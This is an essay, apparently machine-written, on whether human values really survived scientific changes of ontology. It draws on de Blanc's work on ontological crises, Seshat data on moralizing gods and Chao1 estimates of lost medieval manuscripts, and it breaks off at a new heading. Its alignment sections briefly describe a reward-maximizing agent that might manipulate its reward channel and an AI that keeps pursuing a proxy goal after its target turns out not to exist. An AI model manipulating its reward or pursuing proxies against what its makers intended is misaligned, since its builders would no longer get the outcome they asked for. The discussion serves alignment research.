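# Survivorship bias in the historical record of human values under scientific change

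## What is claimed when people say that human values survived science?

Between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, science replaced much of what educated Europeans believed the world contained. Physicists gave up natural purposes, biologists gave up vital forces, and many people stopped believing that humans have immortal souls, but parents still loved their children. People often conclude from such facts that human values survived the scientific revolutions intact, since we kept caring about people after learning that they are made of atoms.

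The claim that human values survived science has lately mattered most to researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Such a system may revise its picture of the world as it learns, perhaps drastically, and nobody can be sure what its goals will amount to afterwards. Human history looks like a precedent. If human values nearly always survived a new picture of the world, that is some reason to expect a machine's goals to survive one too, though how strong a reason is a separate question. The reason is weaker if the historical record suffers from survivorship bias and consists mostly of the values that lasted.

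An *ontology*, in this discussion, is the set of kinds of things that a person, a culture or a machine takes the world to contain. For example, a medieval Christian's ontology included angels and souls, and a modern chemist's includes electrons. *Ontology change* is the replacement of one ontology by another. It need not disturb a goal. The discovery of electrons, for instance, gave nobody a reason to stop repairing roofs. But an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goal refers to something that the new ontology lacks.

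### De Blanc's method

The standard treatment of such crises is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), written at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early alignment research group. In the paper, an agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every state the world could be in, with higher numbers for better states. The rule covers only the states in the agent's ontology, so if the ontology changes, the rule may not assign numbers to the states the agent now believes in.

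Suppose a programmer tells an agent that knows classical physics to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is in effect about atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not mention them at all. The agent can't plan until something settles what the old goal means in the new ontology.

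One possible solution is to define the goal only in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, tries to maximise the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc grants that humans and other animals work partly in a similar way, but rejects this as a general solution because the builder wanted a change in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

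So the goal has to cross over from one ontology to the other. Call the old ontology $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The utility function is defined on the old states:

$$U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$$

What the agent needs is a function running the other way, from new states back to old ones:

$$\phi: O_1 \to O_0$$

The function $\phi$ maps each new state to the old state it best corresponds to, and $U$ scores that old state as before. The composition $U \circ \phi$ is a utility function on the new ontology. This is the most exact form of *reinterpretation*, which means restating a value in the terms of a new ontology. The correspondence need not be one to one or certain. De Blanc lets $\phi$ return a probability distribution over old states, so a new state can be, for example, half one old state and half another.

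The difficulty lies entirely in choosing $\phi$. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled, and to match the states nearly perfectly when the two structures are nearly the same. The reasoning is that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. De Blanc pairs $\phi$ with a second map from old states to new, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse. With a good pair, translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give close to what the first model would have predicted by itself. The two models should also predict similar observations for the agent. The method scores each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and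 picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

In the worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. Surely it should still stand at the right end, though de Blanc allows that one might argue, less plausibly, for the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

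A simple search program, started from random values, got stuck at several different local optima. The correspondence below is the best result of ten runs. The last column applies the same $\phi$ to a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing in the old second cell.

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | New utility, old goal "right end" | New utility, old goal "second cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
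| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right-end goal survives unchanged. The second-cell goal also survives in a way, but it has spread, and the agent now gives half credit for standing in the middle of the corridor, a place that was not in its model when the goal was set. The goals fare differently because the agent can see the ends both before and after the discovery, while the inner cells all look alike. A goal survives easily if it is tied to something the agent can still identify after the discovery.

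De Blanc also checks how much a round trip between the two ontologies loses. An old cell mapped into the new ontology and back returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. In the other direction, the two end cells return to themselves at least as reliably, but the new middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276, which is lower than its probability of returning as each of its neighbours. De Blanc describes both round trips as close to lossless, but this overstates how well the middle cell is preserved.

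De Blanc's claims for the method are modest. It is ad hoc, covers one narrow class of models and would be far too slow on big ones. De Blanc ends the paper by pointing out that humans face ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values, since anyone who wants to build agents that serve human values might need to know. Much of the later argument is about that suggestion.

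### When nothing corresponds

In the corridor, a good $\phi$ exists and a crude program can find it. A thought experiment from 2012 describes a household robot that has no $\phi$. The robot collects spare change. Its world model contains everyday objects, some school physics and a rough psychology of people and pets, and its utility function takes lists of such objects as input. A prankster switches the model to particle physics. The utility function can't process particles, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

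The coins still exist as arrangements of particles, and someone with enough patience could write down which arrangements count as coins. The robot is in crisis because it lacks that translation.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2014) gives the harder case in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines an AI system told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls do not exist. The goal gave weight only to souls in heaven, and nothing in the new ontology corresponds to them, so $\phi$ has nothing to map. Tegmark worries that other goals could fail in the same way, including ones that sound safe to us now, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

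De Blanc's procedure would still produce a mapping $\phi$ for this agent. It matches states by their structure, and in the old ontology full churches led to saved souls, so the best-matching $\phi$ might well map worlds with full churches to old states in which many souls were saved. The agent would then go on filling churches forever. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the agent would have kept its old value in new terms or only the behavior that value used to produce.

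When someone says that people survived the change from souls to atoms, they are treating people like the coin, which turned out to be real but not fundamental. A person still exists under the new physics, whatever a person is made of. The soul, on the AI's new account, turned out not to exist, so the value of saving it lost its object, and we expect those who held that value to notice. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) observes that most of us would call it irrational to stop believing that "souls" is a meaningful concept and yet go on valuing people's souls. By that standard, some values *ought* to lapse when their ontology does, and a record in which every value survived would show that people had failed to think through what they had learned.

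### The robustness claim

The robustness claim is that human values generally survive ontology change, because people reinterpret them. Alignment researchers and their critics have argued about it mostly on web forums. Its defenders have meant rather different things by it.

In 2022, the claim appeared in an argument about how to do alignment research. Some researchers had been trying to specify, on paper, an AI system that would fill the universe with diamond. Diamond seemed easy to define, as carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, but a goal written in terms of atoms runs into trouble when the system adopts a physics without them, a problem known as an ontological crisis. Others replied that some humans already care about diamonds, and that whatever process made them care is real and has an explanation, so researchers should study that process before inventing formal agents. Supporters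 of this argument counted avoiding ontological crises among the things that human minds do well.

This version is more careful than its reputation suggests. Its proponents wanted to find the mechanism by which human values had survived, and said they did not want to extrapolate from the survival alone. But looking for that mechanism assumes that the values did survive, which a critic at the time disputed. In the critic's view, people keep something of their old values, adjust the rest, and afterwards call whatever they kept their true values.

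A bolder version of the claim appeared in the same period, in response to the worry that human values grow out of rough rules of thumb, which tend not to fit into a better account of the world. For example, if someone who disapproves of betting comes to see every choice under uncertainty as a kind of bet, it is hard to say what the disapproval is about. The defender replied that when we found that people were collections of atoms rather than immortal souls, we kept valuing them and redefined what we valued in the new terms. On this view, real values are fully robust to ontology change, and the defender even suggested that this robustness might be what *makes* something a value.

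The defender compared a believer who loses God to a child who walks home looking forward to a cake and finds that nobody has baked one. The child's values haven't changed, because he still likes cake. He has only learned that the world contains less of what he likes than he believed. On this view, the believer would find other things to care about, or would discover that what had mattered all along was something near to faith, perhaps a sense of purpose, and pursue that directly.

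I think the comparison is a poor one, but the report of it needs only the two objections that opponents raised.

The child values cake whether or not there is one in the kitchen, but for many believers God makes other things good, so taking God away also removes the basis for their other values. The other objection concerns the word "we". The medieval people who valued each other as immortal souls are not the same people as the modern ones who value each other as living bodies. Most of the medieval people were never persuaded to change their view. They died, and their descendants kept the word "human" but changed its meaning.

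That second point affects how well de Blanc's picture fits history. In the corridor example, a single agent starts with ontology $O_0$, learns a better one, $O_1$, and translates its goal into it. A convert or an apostate does something like that within one lifetime, but a population mostly doesn't, and a value can look continuous across three centuries even though hardly anyone had to reinterpret it.

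The claim came up again in 2026, in the discussion of an essay about AI goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a very intelligent mind could have a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but argues that a mind that reflects on and improves itself shouldn't be expected to stay bound to such a goal. Part of its argument is that the system would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changed, which takes effort that rivals could spend on something else. It also lists findings that would count against its view, including evidence that reflection does not tend to unsettle parochial goals in humans or AI systems.

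A reader objected that humans obviously keep their goals across ontologies with hardly any trouble. Physics undergraduates, for example, do not usually change their taste in art or give up sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. The reply was that the effect on goals depends on the change in ontology. Losing belief in an all-powerful and perfectly good creator can change a person's goals a great deal, and perhaps a new view of what the self is could too.

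The two examples are compatible. The students show that a very large change in ontology can leave goals alone. The change is larger than most people realise, since on one common reading of quantum mechanics the world has a branching tree of histories instead of a single one. The believer's case shows that losing belief in one thing can be enough to upset a whole life. The damage depends on whether the value depended on the part of the ontology that was removed, and a student's taste in art never depended on classical mechanics. The size of the change is therefore a bad guide to the damage.

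Tegmark disagrees with the defenders of robustness about the human case. He writes that people often change their goals dramatically as they learn and grow wiser, and he sees possible hints that more intelligent people do so more readily. Neither he nor those who say that human goals are stable give figures. Both sides argue from examples, which can show that goals sometimes change or persist, but not how often.

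### The argument in steps

The robustness claim is about how often, so it needs more than the story of persons and atoms. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Certain human values, such as concern for other people, faced ontology change.
2. Those values survived it.
3. Those values are typical of the human values that faced ontology change.
4. Therefore reinterpretation usually preserves human values.

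The conclusion is a claim about how often human values have survived scientific change. It differs from advice such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's rescue principle, which is to look for the nearest thing in the new ontology to what one valued and keep caring about that. This could be good advice even if people usually fail to rescue their values. The conclusion also concerns only humans, so applying it to AI systems requires a further premise about how similar they are to humans.

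The physics students show why the first premise is open to dispute. If a taste in art owed nothing to classical mechanics, then quantum mechanics never tested it. The second premise depends on what counts as the same value afterwards, which the full churches in Tegmark's example leave unclear. Even if both premises are true, and concern for other people did rest on belief in the soul and outlive that belief, the conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise. The charge of survivorship bias is an objection to that third premise.

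The charge of survivorship bias is about where the examples come from. Someone who wants to illustrate human values in general will naturally choose values that people still hold, because those come to mind first and readers will recognise them as values. They would include love of children, but probably not the wish to shorten a dead father's time in purgatory, though plenty of people once cared about that very much and spent money on it. If the examples are all values that people still hold, then all of them will have survived, regardless of what happened to other values.

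The bolder version of the claim, that robustness is what makes something a value, avoids the charge of survivorship bias by holding that values that died out were never real values. This makes the third premise true by definition. The premise would still be true if nine in ten of the things people once cared about had disappeared, so it gives no information about what will happen to the next value whose ontology is overturned.

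## How can a record make values look more durable than they were?

The best-known ancient example of survivorship bias comes from the third book of Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, where it is told by a speaker who doubts that the gods look after people. Diagoras, a Greek poet with a reputation as an atheist, was visiting the island of Samothrace. A friend showed him the painted tablets that sailors had left to thank the gods for bringing them through storms, and asked how he could see so many and still think that the gods ignored human affairs. Diagoras answered that there were no pictures of the sailors who had drowned in shipwrecks.

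Every tablet may have been truthful, but the friend was wrong to judge how often prayer works from a collection that only successes could enter. A larger collection would have made the mistake more convincing but no smaller. This is an example of *survivorship bias*, the error of estimating a success rate from a sample in which failures are less likely to appear.

Historians know of many values that almost nobody now holds, so the record includes some that did not last. The claim that values are robust depends partly on how many other abandoned values are missing from the record.

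### The arithmetic

Take a set of values whose holders all went through a change of ontology, and let $s$ be the share that survived. Let $p$ be the chance that a surviving value appears in the record we consult, and $q$ the chance that a dead one does. These are the *detection probabilities*. The survival rate that a reader of the record observes is then

$$r = \frac{sp}{sp + (1-s)q}$$

The top line is the share of all values that appear in the record as survivors, and the bottom line is the share that appear in the record at all.

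In a hypothetical case, 40 of 100 values survived. The record includes nearly all the survivors ($p = 0.95$) but only three in ten of the values that died out ($q = 0.30$), so it shows 38 survivors and 18 failures. A careful reader who counts them finds a survival rate of 38 in 56, or 68%, and concludes that values usually last. But 60 of the 100 died out, and 42 of those are missing from the record.

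Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can run the calculation backwards:

$$s = \frac{rq}{rq + (1-r)p}$$

In the record, the odds of survival are 38 to 18. Multiplying the 38 by $q/p$, which is about 0.316, gives odds of 12 to 18, or 2 to 3, which is a survival rate of 40%.

The bias depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$. If the two are equal, they cancel, and the observed survival rate is the true one. Even a very incomplete record can therefore be unbiased, as it would be if fires and damp destroyed nine tenths of the evidence without regard to which values later survived. A historian can aim for the same result by listing the values held at a starting date, before anyone knows which will last. A record that has kept every surviving value but only half the failed ones is badly biased, even though it looks excellent.

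The table shows what two observed rates would mean at different ratios.

| Survivors are more likely to be on record by a factor of | True rate if the record shows 68% | True rate if the record shows 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 90% |
| 2 | 51% | 82% |
| 5 | 30% | 64% |
| 10 | 17% | 47% |
| 20 | 10% | 31% |

If $q$ is zero, the record shows a survival rate of 100% whatever the true rate was, and the formula for working back to the true rate gives zero divided by zero. Diagoras's friend was in this position, as is anyone who counts only lasting values as real ones.

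Historians can't easily find the ratio of values that lasted to values that died out, because nobody has a list of the ones that left no trace. They have to reason about how values enter the record and how they drop out of it.

### How dead values drop out

Most human societies had no writing for most of their history, so their values were much more likely to be recorded if they lasted until literate people arrived. Values that died out earlier left at best a few ambiguous objects. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Hawai'i. Seshat, a large databank of historical societies, dates the start of Hawaiian belief in *moralizing gods*, gods or spirits who punish people for wronging one another, to the arrival of Europeans, who wrote the belief down. Polynesian ethnography suggests that Hawaiians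 had held it long before. If they had given it up a century before Europeans arrived, the databank would probably contain no sign of it.

Writing is only one of the steps. In their supplement, Beheim and colleagues list what has to happen before such a belief can reach the databank. People must hold it, and somebody must describe it in enough detail. The description must survive, and scholars must find it, decipher it and report it accurately. Then the databank's researchers must find what the scholars wrote and enter it correctly. Small differences at each step compound. Suppose there are five steps, and a value people still hold has a 95% chance of getting through each, while one that has died out has an 80% chance. About 77% of the values still held would get through all five, but only 33% of those that died out.

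Texts about values people no longer hold would be less likely to survive, mainly because books last when somebody wants them. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened to medieval manuscripts that nobody was keeping for their contents. Parchment is tough, so people made it into small boxes and tailors' measures, and wrapped meat in it. Bookbinders cut it into strips to strengthen spines. Part of a manuscript of *Strengleikar*, a collection of Old Norse tales, was used to stiffen a bishop's mitre. A reader who no longer shares a book's concerns has less reason to save it from reuse, though plenty of books must have perished for reasons unrelated to their contents.

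Historians then select from what is left. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) attacked a habit he named after the British party that saw itself as the champion of liberty. A Whig historian studies the past with constant reference to the present, looks for the people who seem to have been working towards it, and gives them most of the space. According to the preface, the resulting story is "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Such a historian can draw a line from Martin Luther through generations of Whigs to modern liberty. Butterfield calls this line "merely a mental trick", but the historian may come to think that it shows what caused what.

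Butterfield thought that specialists seldom selected material for its relevance to the present while doing research, because anyone who studies a period closely becomes absorbed in it for its own sake. The trouble starts when somebody condenses that research into a general history and needs a rule for what to leave out, and relevance to the present is a convenient one. This is unfortunate for the history of values, because people who argue about human values in general mostly know history from the condensed versions.

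The Whig habit also causes an error that the formula above doesn't cover. A historian who looks for likenesses will find "anticipations" of modern ideas in people who meant something else. Butterfield's example is Magna Carta, which belonged to a feudal world and had implications that modern admirers don't expect. If a general history presents a dead feudal value as an early form of a modern one, the value is recorded but counted as a survivor. In the invented case, if readers mistook 6 of the 18 recorded failures for survivors, the observed survival rate would rise from 68% to 79%.

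It is hard to say how common the habit was, because Butterfield cited none of the historians he criticised, as the American Historical Association (2012) pointed out in a reappraisal eighty years later.

Thomas Kuhn made a similar complaint about science in "The Invisibility of Revolutions", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Scientists learn their subject's history mostly from textbooks, which have to be rewritten after a revolution. The new textbooks present earlier scientists as having worked on the same problems by the same standards as their successors, so the subject seems to have grown by steady addition. Newton, for instance, credited Galileo with discovering how bodies move under a constant force of gravity, but Galileo's account of falling bodies hardly mentions forces.

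Kuhn was writing about theories, and the effect on values is indirect. A student who learns physics from a textbook that omits discarded theories may never find out that educated people once explained the fall of a stone by its natural purpose. A student who doesn't know this has no reason to ask whether any values depended on natural purposes, or what became of them, and so misses both the change in ontology and the values that were lost with it.

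The last selection happens when someone chooses examples for an argument. Abandoned values are easy to overlook because people remember them as beliefs. Most people have heard of purgatory, but they probably think of it as something people used to believe in, so it doesn't occur to them when they discuss whether human values last.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Big Gods and big science*, argue that cherry-picking is inevitable when people test theories about history by anecdote. Even someone who tries to be fair by offering examples on both sides can't tell how much weight each side deserves. They conclude that the only solution is to quantify history. They are probably right, but their own group had earlier shown that quantification can go badly wrong.

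### Filters that work the other way

Some kinds of selection favor values that people no longer hold. A strange custom makes a better story than a familiar one, and professional historians have their own reasons to look for strangeness. Butterfield thought that a historian's chief aim was to explain how the past differed from the present, and that Aquinas was a more enticing subject because he was so remote from us. A library of specialist monographs might therefore contain more about abandoned values than about those that survived.

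People also rarely record what everyone takes for granted. Parents don't need to publish a defense of loving their children. When a practice is losing support, though, people can spend decades producing sermons, laws and pamphlets about it, so the best evidence of a value may date from its decline.

Outside observers can add to this by overlooking whatever resembles their own values. Beheim and colleagues say that early missionaries and colonial officials were often biased against seeing anything that looked Christian in the religions they described. One missionary to the Abipón of Paraguay thought them too "dull" to have any idea of a creator. Two standard anthropological datasets, which rely on this report and two other sources, list the Abipón as having no high god. Such an observer might describe exotic rites at length and miss a concern for fairness that he and the Abipón shared. If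 people still have that concern, the omission makes human values look less durable than they are.

If the detection probabilities in the invented case were swapped, so that 30% of the surviving values and 95% of the dead ones were on record, a reader would count 12 surviving values and 57 dead ones. The observed survival rate would be 17%, although the true rate would still be 40%.

The direction of the bias depends on which record a person uses. Someone who has spent years reading ethnographies could conclude that hardly anything people value is permanent. But the robustness claim grew out of examples that people thought of in conversation, and the bias in those examples almost certainly favors values that survived, though nobody can say by how much.

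### Counting lost stories

Kestemont and colleagues estimated how many medieval heroic and chivalric tales in six languages, such as the romances about King Arthur, have been lost. They counted the surviving medieval manuscripts that contain each known work. Lost works have no known surviving copies, so the count excludes them and the researchers had to infer their number.

Ecologists have a similar problem with rare species that never turn up in a survey. One of their tools is the *Chao1* estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, who is one of the authors of *Forgotten Books*. It needs only two numbers. Let $f_1$ be the number of species seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. The estimated number of species not seen at all is

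$$f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

For literature, a work counts as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. Suppose that 20 works are known, of which 8 survive in one manuscript, 4 in two, and 8 in three or more. Then $f_0$, the estimated number of lost works, is $8^2 / (2 \times 4) = 8$. This gives a total of at least 28 works, so at most 71% (20 of 28) have survived.

Works that survive in a single copy came closest to disappearing, so if many known works depend on one manuscript each, many others were probably lost completely. If every known work survives in a dozen manuscripts, chance destruction can't often have removed all the copies of a work.

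Across the six languages, 799 works survive, 326 of them in a single manuscript and 143 in exactly two. The formula gives about 372 lost works, so 68.3% of an estimated 1,170 original works survive. By an extension of the method, there were originally about 40,600 manuscripts, of which 3,648 (9.0%) are known. This roughly agrees with earlier estimates of around 7% from medieval library catalogues.

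| Language | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| German | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| French | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| All six | 68.3% | 9.0% |

Strictly, these survival rates are upper limits, because Chao1 estimates the smallest number of missing works that fits the counts. The estimate is close to unbiased if the lost works were about as likely to be found as the works that survive in one copy. The figures also leave out stories that people only told aloud.

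Two thirds of the works survived even though nine tenths of the manuscripts were lost, because a work survives as long as one copy does. Popular works had many copies, so they were safe. The survival of the rest depended heavily on how evenly scribes had spread copies across works. French literature was large, but many of its works had few copies, and many of those disappeared. Irish and Icelandic scribes had spread their copies more evenly, and those literatures lost fewer works.

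A value, like a literary work, can survive the loss of many manuscripts. If it appears in thousands of texts, it can still be visible after nine tenths of them are lost. This limits survivorship bias, because the dominant values of a literate society will be on record whether or not they lasted. Medieval Europeans' concern with salvation, for example, was too widely recorded for all the evidence of it to disappear. The losses should be worst among minor and local values, and among the values of people who wrote little.

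The survival rates of the stories don't give $p$ and $q$ for values. Chao1 might, if applied separately to surviving and dead values. In the invented case, suppose a historian finds the 18 dead values, 13 in only one source and 2 in exactly two. Chao1 estimates that 42 more are missing. Of the 38 survivors, 4 appear in only one source and 4 in exactly two, so the estimate is that about 2 are missing. Adding the estimated missing values gives the correct survival rate, 40%.

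I chose those numbers to work out neatly, and real ones would be messier. If one of the 2 dead values found in two sources had also turned up in a third, the estimate of missing dead values would double and the estimated survival rate would fall to 28%. Some sources also copy from others. If one monk recorded a value and another copied it, the value seems to have been found twice independently, which makes the estimate of missing values too low. No estimator can do much about values that had no chance of being written down.

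### When "unknown" became "absent"

The dispute over moralizing gods shows what can happen when researchers don't estimate what is missing from the record. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers cooperate, and so helped large societies form. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, tested this with Seshat data on 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. They concluded that belief in these gods appeared after societies had grown to around a million people.

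Beheim and colleagues then read the code. The main analysis used 801 observations, each recording whether a society had moralizing gods at a given time. The databank's entry was "unknown" for 490 of them, or 61%, and a known absence for only 12. The code turned every unknown into an absence before running the statistics, and the paper didn't mention this.

That leaves 299 observations in which moralizing gods were known to be present. They were present in 96% of the cases where anything was known, but in only 37% of cases after the recoding. One line of code produced that difference. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how common such beliefs were, because the well-documented societies were mostly large and literate.

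The recoding assumed a detection probability of 1. Beheim and colleagues prove this in their supplement by showing that if every unrecorded belief was absent, then every belief that was present must have been recorded. On that assumption, if a South American people without writing had moralizing gods, those gods were certain to appear in the databank, although all record of an otherwise similar religion without such gods could disappear.

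The 2019 paper compared how fast societies became more complex in the seven centuries before and after moralizing gods first appeared in each of 12 regions. Its main result was that growth was faster before. But in 11 of the 12 regions, the gods were not known to be absent at any earlier time, so the date of "first appearance" was the date of first evidence. When Beheim and colleagues moved this date back by one century, the smallest step the data allowed, the result reversed. The t-statistic, whose sign shows which period had faster growth, went from −4.87 to 3.44.

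Conquest added to the distortion. When an empire took over a region, the databank assigned the region the empire's gods and population. The recorded population of the Deccan in India therefore went from 20,000 to 18 million in a century and then back to 20,000. Without the six regions affected by conquest or missionaries, there was no clear difference between the two periods. Using only the known observations, Beheim and colleagues estimated that moralizing gods had typically emerged about 958 years before they first appear in the data.

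Treating a belief as absent before its first record, when its status is unknown, would make it look less durable than it was. A belief that is a thousand years older than its first record has lasted a thousand years longer than it seems to have. The same mistake can also make values look more durable. Someone who concludes that few values died because they can't think of many is also treating the unknown as absent.

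The original team at first defended its result, objecting in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had mishandled the spread of such gods by conquest and diffusion from societies that were already complex. But the team retracted its original paper in July 2021. Retraction Watch (2021) reported that the team's own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions.

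In June 2022 Whitehouse, François and colleagues published *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, a corrected and extended version of their earlier paper. Using an expanded databank and different statistics, they again found that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralizing gods, and that the gods did not help cause the increases. Turchin and colleagues attribute the rise of both complexity and moralizing gods mainly to warfare and agriculture.

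Turchin and colleagues say many of the original "unknowns" should have been "inferred absent", because experts had good grounds for thinking the belief wasn't there. The team reviewed the entries with specialists and justified them in more than 400 pages of narratives and tables, so the new version did not simply repeat the old mistake. Some entries stayed "unknown", including those for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta. Others changed to "present". Hawai'i, for example, is now coded as having some moralizing punishment from the year 1000, centuries before Europeans arrived.

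Critics were not satisfied. In a 2023 commentary, Purzycki and colleagues called the question "unresolved" in their title and objected that inferred absences had replaced most of the missing data. In 2024, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues were still answering other critics in *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The 2021 critics included Ara Norenzayan, who had proposed an early version of the Big Gods hypothesis, and several people who work on a different database of religious history.

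An expert's inference is much better than an automatic zero, but it can still make values look more durable than they were. For the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, the reviewers inferred that morality between people was not the main concern of religion, because it had not been in any known polytheistic religion of pre-Christian Europe. They extended this back to the Bell Beaker period, more than two thousand years before the Romans arrived. They may well be right, but they filled in an early period from later ones by assuming that people's religious concerns stayed much the same in between, which researchers can't assume when they are studying whether values last.

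## When is a value after a scientific change still the same value?

The earlier arithmetic used 100 invented values that were already sorted into survivors and failures. To sort real values, we need a rule for when two values count as the same. Suppose a villager in 1400 worries that her neighbour drinks, swears, and might die unconfessed and go to hell, and someone in the same village today worries that his neighbour drinks and seems lonely. Depending on the rule, either one value has lasted six centuries, or it died and another took its place. Changing the rule can turn a record of nearly complete survival into one of nearly complete loss.

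### Four rules and one neighbour

Under the strictest rule, *same content*, a value survives only if people still care about the same thing, understood in the same terms. The villager cared where an immortal soul would spend eternity. Her successor cares about a man's health and spirits, so the villager's value did not survive. But the rule also counts almost every other value as lost, because an ontology change alters the terms in which people understand what they care about. A medieval mother thought of her baby as a creature with a soul, and would hurry to have it baptised if it looked likely to die. By this rule, a modern atheist's love for her baby is a different value, so parental love as the medieval mother had it has not survived among atheists.

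*Same social role* is a much looser criterion, under which a value survives if some later value serves the same function in society. Concern for souls led people to visit the sick and fund hospitals, and gave them grounds for interfering in each other's lives. Concern for wellbeing does the same, so by this criterion the villager's value survived. Prinzing, in *Metaethical Revisionism*, defends a similar rule for concepts, on which a concept stays the same as long as its function does. That may work for a concept with a definite function, but a value's function can easily be described so broadly that some later value is bound to serve it, since every society has to get its sick looked after somehow. The later value may even require the opposite action. The villager would fetch a priest for a dying man who had refused one, and a hospice nurse would keep the priest out, yet both are following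 a value that serves to guide how people treat the dying.

*Overlap of verdicts* compares what the two values require in particular cases. The old value survives if its successor shares most of its verdicts. The cases should come from the earlier period. A convenient medieval list is the seven spiritual works of mercy in Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, which are ways of meeting a neighbour's spiritual needs. The table shows whether each work agrees with modern concern for wellbeing on a broad and a narrow reading. The broad reading takes the words at face value. The narrow reading assumes that a parish priest who told villagers to instruct and counsel their neighbours meant instruction in the faith and counsel against sin.

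| Spiritual work of mercy | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the ignorant | Agrees | Doesn't agree |
| Counsel the doubtful | Agrees | Doesn't agree |
| Comfort the sorrowful | Agrees | Agrees |
| Reprove the sinner | Doesn't agree | Doesn't agree |
| Forgive injuries | Agrees | Agrees |
| Bear with troublesome people | Agrees | Agrees |
| Pray for everyone | No verdict | No verdict |

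The modern value includes five of Aquinas's seven spiritual works (71%) on the broad reading and three (43%) on the narrow one, so whether the value survives depends on how we describe the cases. It also includes all seven of his bodily works, such as feeding the hungry. Counting those would raise the overlap to at least ten in fourteen, but they mostly show that people still care about their neighbours' bodies. Aquinas ranked the spiritual works higher, although he allowed that a starving man needs food before instruction.

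Under the remaining rule, *acceptance by the earlier holders*, a value is still the same if the people who held it earlier would accept the later version as a continuation of theirs. The villager probably would not accept our concern for wellbeing as a continuation of hers. She would hear that we keep our neighbours sober and comfortable but let them die without a priest, and she would think we had neglected what mattered. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises a similar possibility about the ancient Greeks, who might have been horrified by how little later people would think of a glorious death in battle.

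A critic in 2022 was in effect using this rule when objecting to the word "we" in "we kept valuing people". In the critic's phrase, modern people had only inherited the title of the medieval holders. The critic thought something similar could happen within one life. A committed believer can't imagine being an unbeliever, and a believer who later becomes an apostate is legally the same person, but the believer would not recognise the apostate as a legitimate heir.

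The defender of robustness answered that religions encourage their members to think this way because it keeps them from leaving, and that apostates may later deny that anything so drastic happened. This is a fair reply to the believer's forecast. But the apostate's testimony is also weak, because the apostate holds the later value and has a stake in calling it the same as the earlier one. The acceptance rule is almost useless for counting surviving values. We can't ask the villager, who is dead, and a fair test would require persuading her that there are no souls, after which she would no longer hold the earlier value.

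The best default is to judge whether a value is still the same by how much its verdicts before and after the change overlap. Unlike the rules about content and social role, this test gives different answers for different values, and historians can check the overlap in sermons, wills and court records. The test is also close to Arbital's standard for a successful reinterpretation, which is that a person should by default still see mostly the same things as right afterwards.

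The default needs three safeguards. A historian should fix the list of cases, and their wording, before looking at the later value. The comparison should run from the first version of a value to the last. If a value changes three times and keeps a random 70% of its verdicts each time, only about 34% of the original verdicts will remain, even though each version is recognisably derived from the one before. Finally, the people who hold the later value must believe its new justification. *Science-informed normativity* points out that one possible "reformulation" is to pretend to have the old ontology and act on the old values, which would preserve every verdict without reinterpreting anything.

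Even with these safeguards, the default ignores why people held a value, which may be the part they cared about most. It will therefore sometimes count a value as surviving when its original holders would have considered it lost. It also allows one value to have conflicting successors. *Science-informed normativity* gives the hypothetical example of two people who make sacrifices to avoid coercing others and then come to see themselves as made up of many subagents, each with its own aims. One of them still objects only to coercing other people, while the other decides that using guilt to motivate oneself is coercion too. They now disagree, even though both have kept most of their old verdicts.

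### Reduction and elimination

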